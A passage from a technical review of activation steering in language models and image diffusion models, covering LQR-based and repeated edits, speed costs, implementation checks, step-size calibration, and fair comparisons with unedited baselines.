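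The matrix K_k comes from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method in control theory. LQR minimises a weighted sum of squared distances from the targets and squared correction sizes. Because the sizes are squared, several small corrections add less to the sum than one large one. Two corrections of ½ add ¼ + ¼ = ½, while a single correction of 1 adds 1. The calculation works backwards from the last layer, so each correction takes account of how later layers will change it. If the next layer doubles a change, a correction half as large is enough.

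To make this calculation possible, Skifstad and colleagues replace each layer by its Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. They compute the Jacobians and the matrices K_k once, around average activations, and reuse them for every prompt. This works well only if a layer's Jacobian changes little from one activation to another. In Gemma-2-2B, the dominant directions of Jacobians from different prompts had a similarity of about 0.8 in the early and late layers (1 is a perfect match). In the middle layers, the similarity was only about 0.5, even for prompts on the same subject. The approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where many other methods make their edits, although measuring the activation again at each layer can correct some of the error.

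Activation-LQR reduced toxic continuations on Gemma-2-2B from 4.16% to 0.18%, the lowest rate of the eight steering methods compared. Its text also had the highest perplexity, 12.26 compared with 8.95 without editing, meaning it was less predictable to a separate language model. On Llama-3-8B, toxicity fell from 5.14% to 0.12% and perplexity rose less, from 6.74 to 8.35.

### Editing across the steps of an image generator

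A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each denoising step. Each step is a full pass through the network, so an edit can be applied at every one. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) uses such edits to remove unwanted content from images made by two versions of the generator FLUX.1. It runs the fast version, schnell, for 4 steps and the slower one, dev, for 28.

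The first blocks of these models keep the prompt and the picture in separate streams, and SHIFT edits the prompt's stream. Each denoising step starts with the same prompt embeddings, so the edits carry over to the next step only through the partly finished picture. Each step in the slower model makes a smaller change to the picture, so applying the edit 28 times does not amount to seven times as much editing as in the faster model.

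SHIFT computes a difference of means, scaled to length 1 at each token, from 20 pairs of prompts for an object or 135 pairs for nudity. Konovalova and colleagues found that a vector computed at the first denoising step worked about as well at every later step as a separate vector for each step, so the representation of the concept seems to change little during denoising. Vectors from schnell also worked in dev without recomputation.

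The vector is added to the output of a whole block so that the edit includes the difference the concept had already made to the block's input. Suppose that without the concept a block receives 1 and adds 2, giving 3, and that with the concept it receives 4 and adds 5, giving 9. Changing only what the block adds, from 2 to 5, gives 1 + 5 = 6, which is 3 too low because the input is still 1 instead of 4. Adding the difference between the outputs, 9 − 3 = 6, to the original output of 3 gives the full 9. The same reasoning applies to the residual stream of a language model.

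SHIFT multiplies the edit's strength by two factors. The first is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the name of the concept, limited to a range from zero to a fixed maximum, so unrelated prompts get little or no edit. The second is about p/(1 − p), up to a cap, where p is a linear classifier's estimate of the probability that the concept is present in the current activation. This factor is about 0.25 for p = 0.2 and 4 for p = 0.8. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, SHIFT cut the number of nude body parts detected in schnell's output from 612 to 105. Stronger edits removed more but lowered image quality and made the pictures match their prompts less closely.

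PID steering also works on schnell. Nguyen and colleagues applied it at most of the network's normalisation layers to give pictures a cyberpunk or steampunk style. At medium strengths, it produced more of the style than the proportional version did but preserved the content slightly less well.

### What the edit costs in speed

A fixed vector barely increases the time per token. The extra time for a repeated edit depends on N and the size of the function that computes v. In K-Steering, for example, every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, so the extra time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

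| Method | Steps per token | Model | Tokens per second, unedited | Tokens per second, edited | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 3 | Gemma-2-2B | 29.3 | 19.3 | 1.52 times |
| FLAS | 3 | Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 12.6 | 1.39 times |
| ODESteer | 10 | Falcon-7B | 117.7 | 107.4 | 1.10 times |
| ODESteer | 10 | Mistral-7B | 116.3 | 105.9 | 1.10 times |
| ODESteer | 10 | Llama-3.1-8B | 114.8 | 106.8 | 1.08 times |

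ODESteer takes more steps but slows generation much less, because its score is a weighted sum of 8,000 features, while each FLAS step is roughly equivalent to an extra transformer layer. The unedited speeds show that the two methods were measured on very different setups, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. With FLAS, processing a prompt takes 1.57 times as long as without editing on the 2B model and 1.64 times as long on the 9B model. Jin and colleagues expect better-optimised code to reduce the extra time per generated token to about 25–30% and 18–22%, respectively.

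The choice of software can affect generation speed more than the edit itself. Xu and colleagues built EasySteer on vLLM, a program designed to serve many requests at once, and measured its speed on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When it processed long answers in batches, adding a vector at all 28 layers reduced throughput by 6.5%, from 7,563 to 7,074 tokens per second. An older framework, repeng, generated 317 tokens per second with the same kind of edit. When EasySteer handled one request at a time, the slowdown was 16%, and editing a single layer was enough to cause most of it.

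Xu and colleagues took these measurements with all-zero vectors. A real edit can make answers longer or shorter, which changes the total time even if each token takes equally long. Zeros leave the text unchanged, so the difference in speed comes only from the added computation.

### Implementation errors and how to find them

Most mistakes in the code that applies the edit do not stop the program. The model still generates fluent text, so the experimenter may conclude that the edit is weak or harmful when the program never applied it correctly. The following checks use short prompts and select the most likely token at each step, so that random sampling does not hide a difference.

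| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| The hook never runs, or the model ignores its result | Add an enormous vector, which should turn the output into nonsense |
| The hook drops part of the layer's output or changes its number format | Set T = 0, which should reproduce the unedited scores |
| The hook runs twice, or the loop takes one step too many | Replace v with a constant vector u, which should move the activation by T·u for every N |
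| The clock starts at the wrong value | Replace v with t·u, which should give a total change of u/3 for T = 1 and N = 3 |
| The hook sits at the wrong layer | Run a training example without earlier edits and compare the activation at the hook with the recorded one |
| The hook edits the wrong positions | Generate with and without the cache and compare the scores |
| Padding shifts positions in a batch | Run a prompt alone and in a batch and compare the scores |
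| The library has switched off gradients | Take one tiny step up the scoring function and confirm that the score rises |
| The edit leaks into the baseline | Run the baseline before and after the edited model, which should give the same text |

Setting T = 0 is a better test than setting N = 0, because the program still runs the whole edit. This test is especially useful when moving code between models, since some models return a layer's activation alone and others return it along with other values. EasySteer includes code to handle these differences.

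The cache test catches a common ambiguity in hooks that edit only the last position in each pass. With the cache on, such a hook gradually edits the whole answer, because earlier edited values stay stored. With the cache off, the model recomputes the entire text in each pass, and the hook edits only the newest token. Removing the hook doesn't remove edited keys and values from the cache, so a program that reuses a stored prompt may also carry the edit into a baseline run that is supposed to be unedited.

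Rounding can erase repeated edits when each one is small. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. Adding 0.1 to 100 therefore rounds back to 100, so ten such steps leave the number unchanged, while a single step of 1 gives 101. A comparison between one step and ten could favour the single step only because of rounding. Running the inner loop in 32-bit numbers and converting only the final result avoids this.

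## Choosing the number of applications and the step size

An edit requires choosing the number of applications, N, and the step size. Raising N increases the total editing only if the step size stays fixed, so the effect of a larger N depends on what each experiment held constant.

| Method | What stays fixed | Steps tried | New training for each step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Steering | Step size | 1 to 10 | No |
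| FLAS | Horizon, T = 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 | Apparently yes |
| ODESteer | Horizon, chosen for each model | 1 to 20 | No |

### More steps of the same size

Oozeer and colleagues varied the number of applications and the step size while steering Llama-3.2-3B towards "empirical grounding" and away from "straw man reframing". A language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each edited answer with the unedited one, decided whether the steering had succeeded and rated its strength from 0 to 5. The score is the average strength divided by 5, multiplied by the success rate. An incoherent answer counts as a failure with strength 0, so it lowers both factors. If eight of ten answers succeed at full strength and two are incoherent, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

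With step sizes up to 1, the score kept improving as the number of steps rose to ten, and Oozeer and colleagues expect more steps to help further. With sizes between 1 and 3, the score peaked sharply within a few steps. The best results came from two steps of 2.6 or 3.0. With sizes above 3, a few steps made the text incoherent, and the score fell to zero.

Since each added step also increased the total amount of editing, much of this pattern may only show that there is a best total. Two steps of 3.0 add up to 6, and smaller steps need more applications to reach that total. Ten steps of 1.0 add up to 10 without a collapse, which suggests that small steps tolerate more total editing. But K-Steering can shrink successive steps, and Oozeer and colleagues do not state the decay rate they used here. At a rate of 0.9, ten steps starting at 1.0 would add up to only 6.5.

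They also searched for the best setting for six pairs of debating styles, once with a single step and once with up to ten. In each pair below, the edit steers towards the first style and away from the second. The sums assume no decay.

| Pair | Size of single step | Score | Several steps | Sum of sizes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden / Reductio | 4.2 | 0.80 | 7 of 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.80 |
| Burden / Straw man | 9.4 | 0.72 | 8 of 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.79 |
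| Empirical / Reductio | 3.4 | 0.80 | 8 of 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.80 |
| Precedent / Burden | 3.8 | 0.81 | 6 of 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.77 |
| Reductio / Analogy | 10.2 | 0.80 | 3 of 1.8 | 5.4 | 0.63 |
| Reductio / Concession | 6.2 | 0.59 | 7 of 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.57 |

The average score is 0.75 with one step and 0.73 with several, so repeating the edit brought no overall gain. Repetition did let smaller steps reach similar scores, but it required more computation.

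However, the two halves of the table may not describe the same edit. For the single steps, Oozeer and colleagues trained the classifier at layer 14 and used it to edit the residual stream at every layer. For the repeated steps, they say only that they ran the experiments "on layer 14", which could mean the layer of the classifier or the only layer they edited. The sample answers they print for repeated steps come from edits at all layers, which suggests, but does not prove, that they meant the layer of the classifier.

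The search over repeated steps covered sizes from 0.2 to 4.6 in increments of 0.4 and counts from 1 to 10, so it included a single step of 3.8. For Precedent / Burden, that setting scored 0.81 in the single-step search, but the best score in the repeated-step search was 0.77. Either the edited layers differed, or the same setting can score 0.04 lower on another run. In both cases, small differences between the two halves of the table mean little. The repeated-step search also didn't cover the single steps of 6.2, 9.4 and 10.2 that scored best for three of the pairs.

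### Dividing a fixed horizon in FLAS

Jin and colleagues kept the horizon at T = 2 and changed only how many steps FLAS takes to cover it. They tested Gemma-2-2B on 100 concepts absent from training, with ten prompts per concept. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

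| Steps | Step size | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.837 | 0.790–0.884 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.928–1.010 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.015 | 0.968–1.060 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.981 | 0.936–1.024 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.011 | 0.962–1.058 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.020 | 0.974–1.064 |

The second step provides about three quarters of the gain from one step to three. In tests that compared the same concepts under both settings, one and two steps were significantly worse than three, while four, five and ten did not differ significantly from three.

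Jin and colleagues appear to have trained a separate network for each row, since they use the same number of steps in training as at run time and refer to the ten-step network as a separate checkpoint. The first row therefore shows what a network can do when trained for a single step, rather than how a multi-step network performs when stopped after one. This makes a benefit from repetition harder to show, because a network trained for three steps would probably do worse if stopped after one.

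The gap could be due to extra computation rather than the path, because the three-step edit runs the block three times instead of once. Jin and colleagues saw no improvement when they added a second and a third block to the three-step version, but they did not add blocks to the single-step version, which would show whether extra computation alone closes the gap.

The random horizon used in training may also put the single-step network at a disadvantage. Its clock is always 0, so the network gets no information about T and has to learn one velocity that works at every strength. Training a single-step network only at T = 2 would remove this disadvantage.

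The confidence intervals reflect the choice of concepts but not the randomness of training. The score for four steps is lower than for three or five for no obvious reason, so differences of about 0.03 may come from this randomness alone. The gap of 0.178 between one step and three is much larger.

#### The shape of the path

To see where the steps move the activations, Jin and colleagues ran the ten-step network on 60 concepts with ten prompts each, at eight horizons from 0.5 to 4. They averaged the activations over 40 generated tokens and plotted the displacements along their main directions of variation. The plots show the bend described earlier, after which a longer horizon moves the activation further in the concept's own direction.

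The layers above the edit receive only the final activation, so a straight jump to the same endpoint would produce exactly the same text as a curved path. The plots therefore support a weaker claim than Jin and colleagues' conclusion that effective steering requires curved paths with several steps. Taking several steps is useful if it helps determine where the endpoint should be, and the step-count experiment is better evidence for that than the curvature of the paths.

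#### Longer horizons

Jin and colleagues also raised T to 4, twice the largest value in training, while keeping three steps. This increased the step size to 1.33 and the clock value at the last step to 2.67, compared with a maximum of 1.33 in training. On Gemma-2-2B, the concept rating rose steadily to 1.33 at T = 4, but fluency dropped to 0.85. The unedited answers they print as examples have a fluency of only 1, so the loss is smaller than the 0–2 scale suggests.

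The training penalty that keeps concepts apart matters most at these long horizons. Without it, the concept rating levelled off near 1.05 at about T = 1.5 and then declined, and fluency was around 0.2 at T = 4. Raising T also partly made up for scarce training data. It substantially increased the concept rating for networks trained on 500 or about 1,900 concepts instead of 16,000.

### How much of ODESteer's gain comes from repetition

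Zhao and colleagues ran a one-step control that kept ODESteer's learned score but took a single step instead of ten. They also tested Inference-Time Intervention, an older method that adds a fixed vector obtained from ordinary logistic regression. Comparing these results with those of the unedited model and the full ten-step method allows the total gain to be divided into parts. The numbers are the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

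| Model | Unedited | Fixed vector | ODESteer, one step | ODESteer, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.0 | 34.7 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 46.4 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 54.4 | 62.1 | 63.2 |

On Llama, ODESteer raises the score by 18.2 points over the unedited model. A fixed direction accounts for 9.4 of those points, making the direction depend on the starting activation adds 7.7, and recomputing it along the way adds only 1.1. A single step achieves 94% of the gain on Llama, 91% on Mistral and 89% on Falcon. The share is between 84% and 96% for toxicity, and between 63% and 80% for helpfulness, where the total gains are smaller.

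Ten steps beat one in all nine combinations of model and task, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each result averages only three runs. For truthfulness, the gaps of 1.1 to 1.8 points are larger than the spread between runs, which is at most 0.8. For helpfulness, the gaps of 1.6 to 2.3 points are smaller than the larger of the two spreads on every model. For toxicity, the gap is within the spread on Mistral and slightly outside it on the other two models.

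Zhao and colleagues searched for the fixed vector's best strength but mention no separate search for the control's best horizon. The control takes one straight step with the same total length as the edit's ten steps, so it moves the activation further than the ten-step edit, whose path bends. The control might work better with a shorter horizon, in which case the true benefit of repetition could be even smaller than the table suggests.

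Zhao and colleagues also kept T fixed and tried between 1 and 20 steps. Truthfulness rose slightly at first and then levelled off. Replacing Euler steps with the Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the direction four times per step to follow the curve more closely, added 0.6 points on Falcon, 0.3 on Mistral and 0.1 on Llama. Ten Euler steps are therefore accurate enough. They attribute this stability to a score that gives a reliable direction everywhere. Alternatively, the direction may hardly turn over the distance travelled, in which case even a single step would be fairly accurate. Measuring the angle between the first step and the last would show which explanation is right.

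FLAS gains much more from extra steps than ODESteer does, and their designs may explain why. ODESteer's steps all follow one fixed score, so adding steps only makes the path more accurate. FLAS trains its steps together, and its clock lets each one do something different, so a second step adds a new operation.

#### Strength settings do not carry over

Llama's truthfulness depended more on the horizon than on the number of steps. A short horizon steered too little, and a long one damaged the text. The useful range also depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues used horizons of 20 to 23 for Falcon, 3 to 4 for Mistral and 4 to 6 for Llama. Because their velocity always has length 1, these numbers are distances in activation space, so a setting that works on Falcon would move Mistral's activations five to seven times too far.

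The best step size also varies between layers of the same model. When Oozeer and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B towards appeals to precedent and away from reductio ad absurdum, the best step size was 0.7 at layer 4, 1.0 at layer 7, 4.5 at layer 14 and 25 at layer 27. Part of this difference may come from the classifiers, since each layer has its own and K-Steering does not normalise the gradient.

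For the same reason, horizons from different methods can't be compared directly. In FLAS, T = 2 multiplies a velocity that can have any length, while in ODESteer, T = 5 is a distance of 5. A setting is easier to interpret if the experimenter also reports how far the activation moved relative to its usual length.

### Limits found in image generators

The effects of too much editing are easy to see in image generators. Jahanian and colleagues trained a fixed direction for each kind of change, then moved the latent code increasingly far along it. Beyond some distance, the picture either stopped changing or no longer looked real. When they zoomed in on a Persian cat, it grew at first, then stayed the same size however far they moved the code. Zooming out eventually distorted the cat without making it any smaller. Moving along the rotation direction did not rotate a pizza at any distance.

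They measured the perceptual distance between images made at neighbouring strengths to detect when the images stopped changing. This distance shrank near the limit. They detected unrealistic images with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. The Fréchet distance rose sharply for vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels and increased for zooms beyond a factor of eight.

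How far an edit can go depends on the generator's training data. The training photographs show laptops at many sizes but robins at only a few, and Jahanian and colleagues could zoom much further on laptops. They could recolour a jellyfish but not a goldfinch, and a sports car but not a fire engine. Across 100 kinds of object, more variety in the photographs correlated with a larger achievable change for every type of edit they tested. When they trained a small generator of handwritten digits on shifted, zoomed and rotated examples, the range of usable edits grew. The limit therefore comes at least partly from the generator, so a better step size cannot remove it.

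The same paper compares straight paths with the repeated edit described earlier. The two gave similar results overall. For zooming, the straight path fell short of the target size, while the repeated edit got closer but produced less realistic pictures. Jahanian and colleagues suggest that the straight path stays out of unrealistic regions because it cannot bend toward the target. More accurate steps can thus make the output worse when the target is out of reach.

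### A theory of strength

The theory by Taimeskhanov and colleagues helps explain why stronger editing first helps and then harms. Its simplified language model assigns an activation to each context and turns it into token scores with a single matrix. The theory assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly, that each concept is a separate set of tokens, and that the edit adds αv, with v a difference of means. For each token z, define

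M(z) = (mean log-probability of z in contexts with the concept) − (mean log-probability of z in contexts without it).

Adding αv then raises the score of z by αM(z), up to a constant shared by all tokens, so the new probability is

p_α(z) = p(z)·e^{αM(z)} / Σ p(y)·e^{αM(y)},

where the sum runs over all tokens y. Suppose a model is about to describe someone's mood and can choose between three words, "fine", "happy" and "ecstatic", for which M is 0, 1 and 2. The edit steers towards joy.

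| α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Joyful words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The total probability of joyful words keeps rising as α increases, but the probability of "happy" peaks near α = 1 and then declines. A token gains probability only while its M is above the current average, and that average rises with α. Eventually the token with the highest M displaces all the others. A concept detector's score is highest at that stage, even though the model outputs almost nothing but that token.

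The formula also implies that a small edit raises the model's average prediction error by about ½·Var(M)·α², where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens the model would normally produce. In the example the variance is 0.44, so an edit with α = 0.1 adds about 0.0022 and one with α = 0.2 adds four times as much.

To test the predictions, Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real models towards twelve concepts and sampled 32 answers to each of twelve prompts at every strength. The concept's presence rose in an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where the share of answers with the concept dipped because a dash or a full stop became the most likely token and the answers degenerated. Prediction error levelled off at large strengths, once the output no longer depended on the prompt.

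The α at which each token's probability peaks depends on the context, so no single α is best for every prompt. The theory also covers only fixed vectors. In a repeated edit, the displacement may grow more slowly than T, or it may reach a fixed point, where both the displacement and the probabilities stop changing.

### Setting a position instead of pushing

Every method so far in this section pushes the activation by some amount, so the result depends on where it started. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, propose choosing where the activation should end up. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1, ā the mean of the activations with the behaviour and b̄ the mean of those without it. A strength α between −1 and 1 picks a target point on the line between the two means,

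t(α) = ½(1 + α)ā + ½(1 − α)b̄,

and the edit moves the activation along u until it is level with that point:

h' = h + (u·(t(α) − h))u.

Suppose the two means lie at 5 and 1 along u. At α = 1, an activation at 2 moves up by 3 and one at 6 moves down by 1, so both end at 5. At α = 0, both would end at 3. Applying the edit again changes nothing, so the number of applications doesn't matter. It would matter if each application covered only half of the remaining distance, because the activation would then approach the target in smaller and smaller steps.

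Setting the position also moves the activation at every token to the same place along u, which erases any other information encoded in how the tokens differed along that direction.

For ordinary pushing, Ogasawara and colleagues propose finding the useful range of strengths by applying the vector at many strengths to training questions with two answer options and measuring how strongly the model prefers the option that matches the behaviour. They then look for an interval containing zero over which this preference rises steeply from close to its lowest value to close to its highest. For a power-seeking vector, the preference stopped falling when the strength was lowered past about −0.6, peaked at about 0.5 and declined beyond that. Rescaling the interval to run from −1 to 1 gives strengths a similar meaning for every vector.

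Setting and pushing worked about equally well for a single trait, but the difference was larger when Llama 3.1 8B was steered towards being truthful, unbiased and non-toxic at the same time. The numbers below are the percentages of questions on which the model preferred the desired answer.

| Edit | Bias | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Pushing at the usual strength | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
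| Pushing within the useful range | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Setting the position | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |

At the usual strength, the vectors made the model perform worse than it did without an edit. Limiting the strength recovered most of the loss, but the edited model still did not outperform the unedited one. A comparison at a default strength could therefore reject a vector that only needed a lower strength. These questions only require the model to choose between two given answers, so they would not reveal an edit that ruins longer text.

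### A calibration procedure

Combining the experiments above gives a procedure for a new edit. It assumes that the layer and token positions are already fixed and that some prompts are held out for a final test.

1. Measure the usual length of the activations at the chosen layer, and record how far each edit moves them.
2. Apply the edit once, doubling the step size until the text breaks down. This gives an upper limit.
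3. Narrow the limit down with a binary search for the largest strength that still gives coherent text.
4. Below that limit, choose the strength that shows the behaviour best while keeping the loss of quality within a budget set in advance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other numbers of applications, such as 2, 3, 5 and 10, searching for the best horizon each time.
6. Keep the smallest number of applications that no larger number clearly beats, and test it on the unused prompts.

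Step 4 follows Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who suggest maximising the concept's presence while keeping prediction error within a set limit. Step 5 uses the best horizon for the single application, which the ODESteer comparison apparently did not do. The procedure is different for an edit like FLAS, whose training fixes the number of steps, so a user can adjust only T. Values of T outside the training range need a separate fluency test.

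#### Searching for the largest coherent strength

Oozeer and colleagues start the binary search with a range of strengths, typically from 0.1 to 1,024, and test the middle. If the text is coherent, they continue in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. After twelve rounds, they keep the largest strength that produced coherent text. They repeat the search for every combination of behaviours.

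In each round, the edited model writes 20 texts and GPT-4o-mini rates the coherence of each from 0 to 100. The strength fails if more than one text scores below a threshold, which Oozeer and colleagues set between 30 and 60. The full search generates 240 texts for each combination.

Twelve halvings reduce this range to an interval about 0.25 wide. That is precise enough for a best strength of 25 but too coarse for one of 0.7, so early layers need a smaller starting range or a search on a logarithmic scale.

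A test on twenty texts is also noisy. A strength that produces incoherent text 10% of the time still passes in 39% of tests, and one that does so only 5% of the time fails in 26%. After an early wrong result, the search stays in the wrong half of the range, so it makes sense to generate more texts when a result is close and to retest the final strength.

The search also assumes that the most effective strength is the largest coherent one. At high strength, an edit may overshoot and show less of the behaviour while the text still reads well, so step 4 measures the behaviour separately. A coherence score also misses answers that are fluent but off topic. The judge's instructions mention the question, but the prompt that Oozeer and colleagues print includes only the generated text. Jin and colleagues rate instruction following separately, which catches such answers.

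#### Recognising too much editing

| Problem | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Neighbouring strengths give nearly the same output | Stop at the shorter horizon |
| Overshoot | Successive steps point in opposite directions, or the behaviour weakens while the text stays coherent | Use smaller steps over the same horizon |
| Collapse | Repeated words or punctuation, or the same next-token probabilities for unrelated prompts | Shorten the horizon |

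Saturation can happen in the activation or in the layers after it. With the earlier field v(h) = 2 − h and a step size of 0.5, the activation saturates because each step is half as long as the one before. In the Persian cat example, the code kept moving in full-sized steps, but the picture stopped changing. Recording the length of each step distinguishes the two cases, except in methods such as ODESteer that keep every step the same length.

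With a step size of 1.5, the same field moves the activation from 0 to 3, then back to 1.5 and up to 2.25. The alternating direction is a clear sign of overshoot. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine similarity between successive steps reveals this alternation. A value near −1 means that a step undoes part of the previous one.

Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps tests whether the steps are too large or the horizon too long, because the total amount of editing stays the same. If the output recovers, the steps were too large. If it doesn't, either the horizon is too long or the learned direction is wrong. The next test should be a shorter horizon, since a wrong direction will fail to produce the behaviour there too.

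## Designing a comparison with the unedited model

After choosing the step size and how many times to apply the edit, an experimenter can measure its effect by running the model with and without it. The comparison is fair only if nothing else differs between the two runs.

### Matching the two runs

Both models should answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings and the same limit on answer length. A longer answer has more chances to show the behaviour by accident. If each sentence has a 5% chance of mentioning a concept, an answer of ten sentences mentions it 40% of the time and one of twenty sentences 64% of the time. An edit that only made answers longer would appear to work. Edits can change the length even under the same limit, so the results should also include the actual lengths.

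Published numbers don't always come from matched runs. Jin and colleagues allowed FLAS up to 256 tokens per answer, but they took many of their baseline scores from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 written concepts which limits answers to 128 tokens. The longer limit could help FLAS show a concept or give it more room to make mistakes. Finding out how it affected the comparison would require rerunning the baselines at 256 tokens.

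The baseline should come from the same program as the edited answers, with the edit turned off, and its text must match the original model's word for word. If sampling is random, the baseline and the original model need the same seed. They should also use the same batches, because a different batch size can change the rounding and so change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. A second baseline run with a new seed shows how much the scores vary when the model stays the same.

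For each prompt, the experimenter subtracts the unedited score from the edited one, then averages these paired differences. Some prompts are hard for both models, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. In Jin and colleagues' step-count experiment, three steps scored 0.045 higher than two on the same 100 concepts. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 0.032, so the difference could easily be chance. Their paired test implies a standard error of about 0.017, which makes the difference statistically significant. Without pairing, they would have needed more than three times as many concepts for the same precision.

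### Choosing the settings on separate data

Trying many strengths and reporting the best score on the same prompts overstates the effect, because the best score is partly luck. Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths for each concept on ten prompts, using five of the prompts to choose the strength and the other five to score it.

The split prevents an upward bias that would appear even if all 14 strengths were equally good. In Jin and colleagues' data, scores for one concept vary by about 0.43 from prompt to prompt, so an average over five prompts has a standard error of 0.19. If the errors were independent, the highest of 14 such averages would exceed the true value by about 0.33, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Averaging over hundreds of concepts would not remove this bias, because the bias raises every concept's score.

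*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) chooses strengths on the same prompts it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this may make the results optimistic. The bias is probably small, because the paper chooses one strength for each method based on average results over all concepts, instead of a separate strength for each concept based on five prompts.

Raj (2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*) separates the data more strictly. For each of seven behaviours, one set of examples is used to build a difference-of-means vector, a second to choose the layer and strength, and a third for the final test. For sycophancy, the sets contain 900, 300 and 300 examples. Raj also splits each of three general ability tests into one part for choosing the strength and one for the final test. Raj chooses the strength that changes behaviour most while keeping the loss on every ability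 test within a set limit. Zero is always a candidate, so the procedure can select no edit. Raj does not change the settings after this, even if the edit fails the final test.

The effects on behaviour carried over well to new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but the limits on ability loss held less reliably. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the nonzero edits passed the final tests of both behaviour and ability, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

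Some of the failures at the 1-point limit may reflect imprecise measurement instead of real damage. Raj requires both the measured loss and the lower end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit. Suppose a harmless edit changes 6% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half of them for the better. The change in accuracy then has a standard error of 0.63 points, and the lower end of a 95% interval lies about 1.2 points below the measured change. This edit would fail a 1-point limit more often than not, so a limit this tight needs more questions.

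### Controls and what each rules out

Comparison with the unedited model can show that an edit has an effect, but not which part of the edit causes it or whether something simpler would do the same. Each control below tests a different alternative explanation.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size has the same effect |
| Same method with shuffled labels | The procedure has this effect whatever the examples show |
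| Edit for another behaviour | Any learned direction has the same effect |
| Fixed steering vector | A direction that ignores the current activation works as well |
| One-step control | Repetition adds nothing |
| Prompting baseline | Asking for the behaviour works as well |
| Fine-tuned model | Training the weights on the same examples works as well |

The last four controls each need their own search for the best strength or training settings; otherwise the comparison will favour the edit. The random direction instead has to match the edit's size. For a repeated edit, this means measuring the total displacement at each token and adding a random vector of the same length.

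*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random directions per steering vector, keeps them fixed across all questions and answer formats, and subtracts their effect from the vector's. The results varied little between random directions but much more between answer formats. The standardised effect averaged 4.94 in the original format and zero when the answer encoding was reversed. Researchers who use only one format in a multiple-choice test could therefore mistake a preference for an answer label for a change in behaviour.

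A random direction is an easy control to beat. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 0.016, so it hardly moves the activation along directions that the model uses. Shuffling the labels is a harder test because the resulting vector still comes from real activations. Yang and colleagues do this by dividing the training examples into two groups at random and taking the difference of means. Raj uses both controls, plus a third that changes the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the edit does. The steering vectors clearly outperformed all three.

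However, shuffling the labels does not completely remove the behaviour. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines how much of the target direction remains when each pair's difference gets a random sign. Suppose each difference is the sum of a shared vector of length 1, which represents the behaviour, and an unrelated individual vector of length 2. Averaging n pairs with random signs shrinks both parts to about 1/√n of their length, so their ratio stays the same. After rescaling to the original length, the control typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the shared vector, positive or negative, and using more pairs does not reduce this overlap. Averaging the effects over many shuffles largely solves the problem, because the remaining part points towards the behaviour in about half of the shuffles and away from it in the rest.

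The prompting baseline depends on who writes the prompt. Wu and colleagues have a language model write instructions for each concept. Yang and colleagues test both this and a fixed template, which is closer to what an ordinary user would type. A fine-tuned model should be trained on the same examples as the edit and tested on the same concepts. To save computation, Wu and colleagues fully fine-tuned models for only 20 of their 500 concepts, so the average for full fine-tuning is not directly comparable with the others.

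### Testing an edit at its natural scale

An edit can pass these controls and still work by pushing activations far outside their usual range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests for this by comparing the edit with a natural change, one that occurs without editing. Each prompt gives ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and then a new word. A shuffled version contains the same words but pairs them wrongly, which hides the task. The natural change is the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token.

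The researchers chose one task, layer and strength for each of two models, then tested 64 new prompts. They added a steering vector while the model processed the shuffled prompt and measured how far this shifted the probabilities towards the right answer. In the table, a value of 1 is the shift they got by replacing the last token's activation, at the chosen layer and every later layer, with the one from the correct prompt.

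| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at the chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
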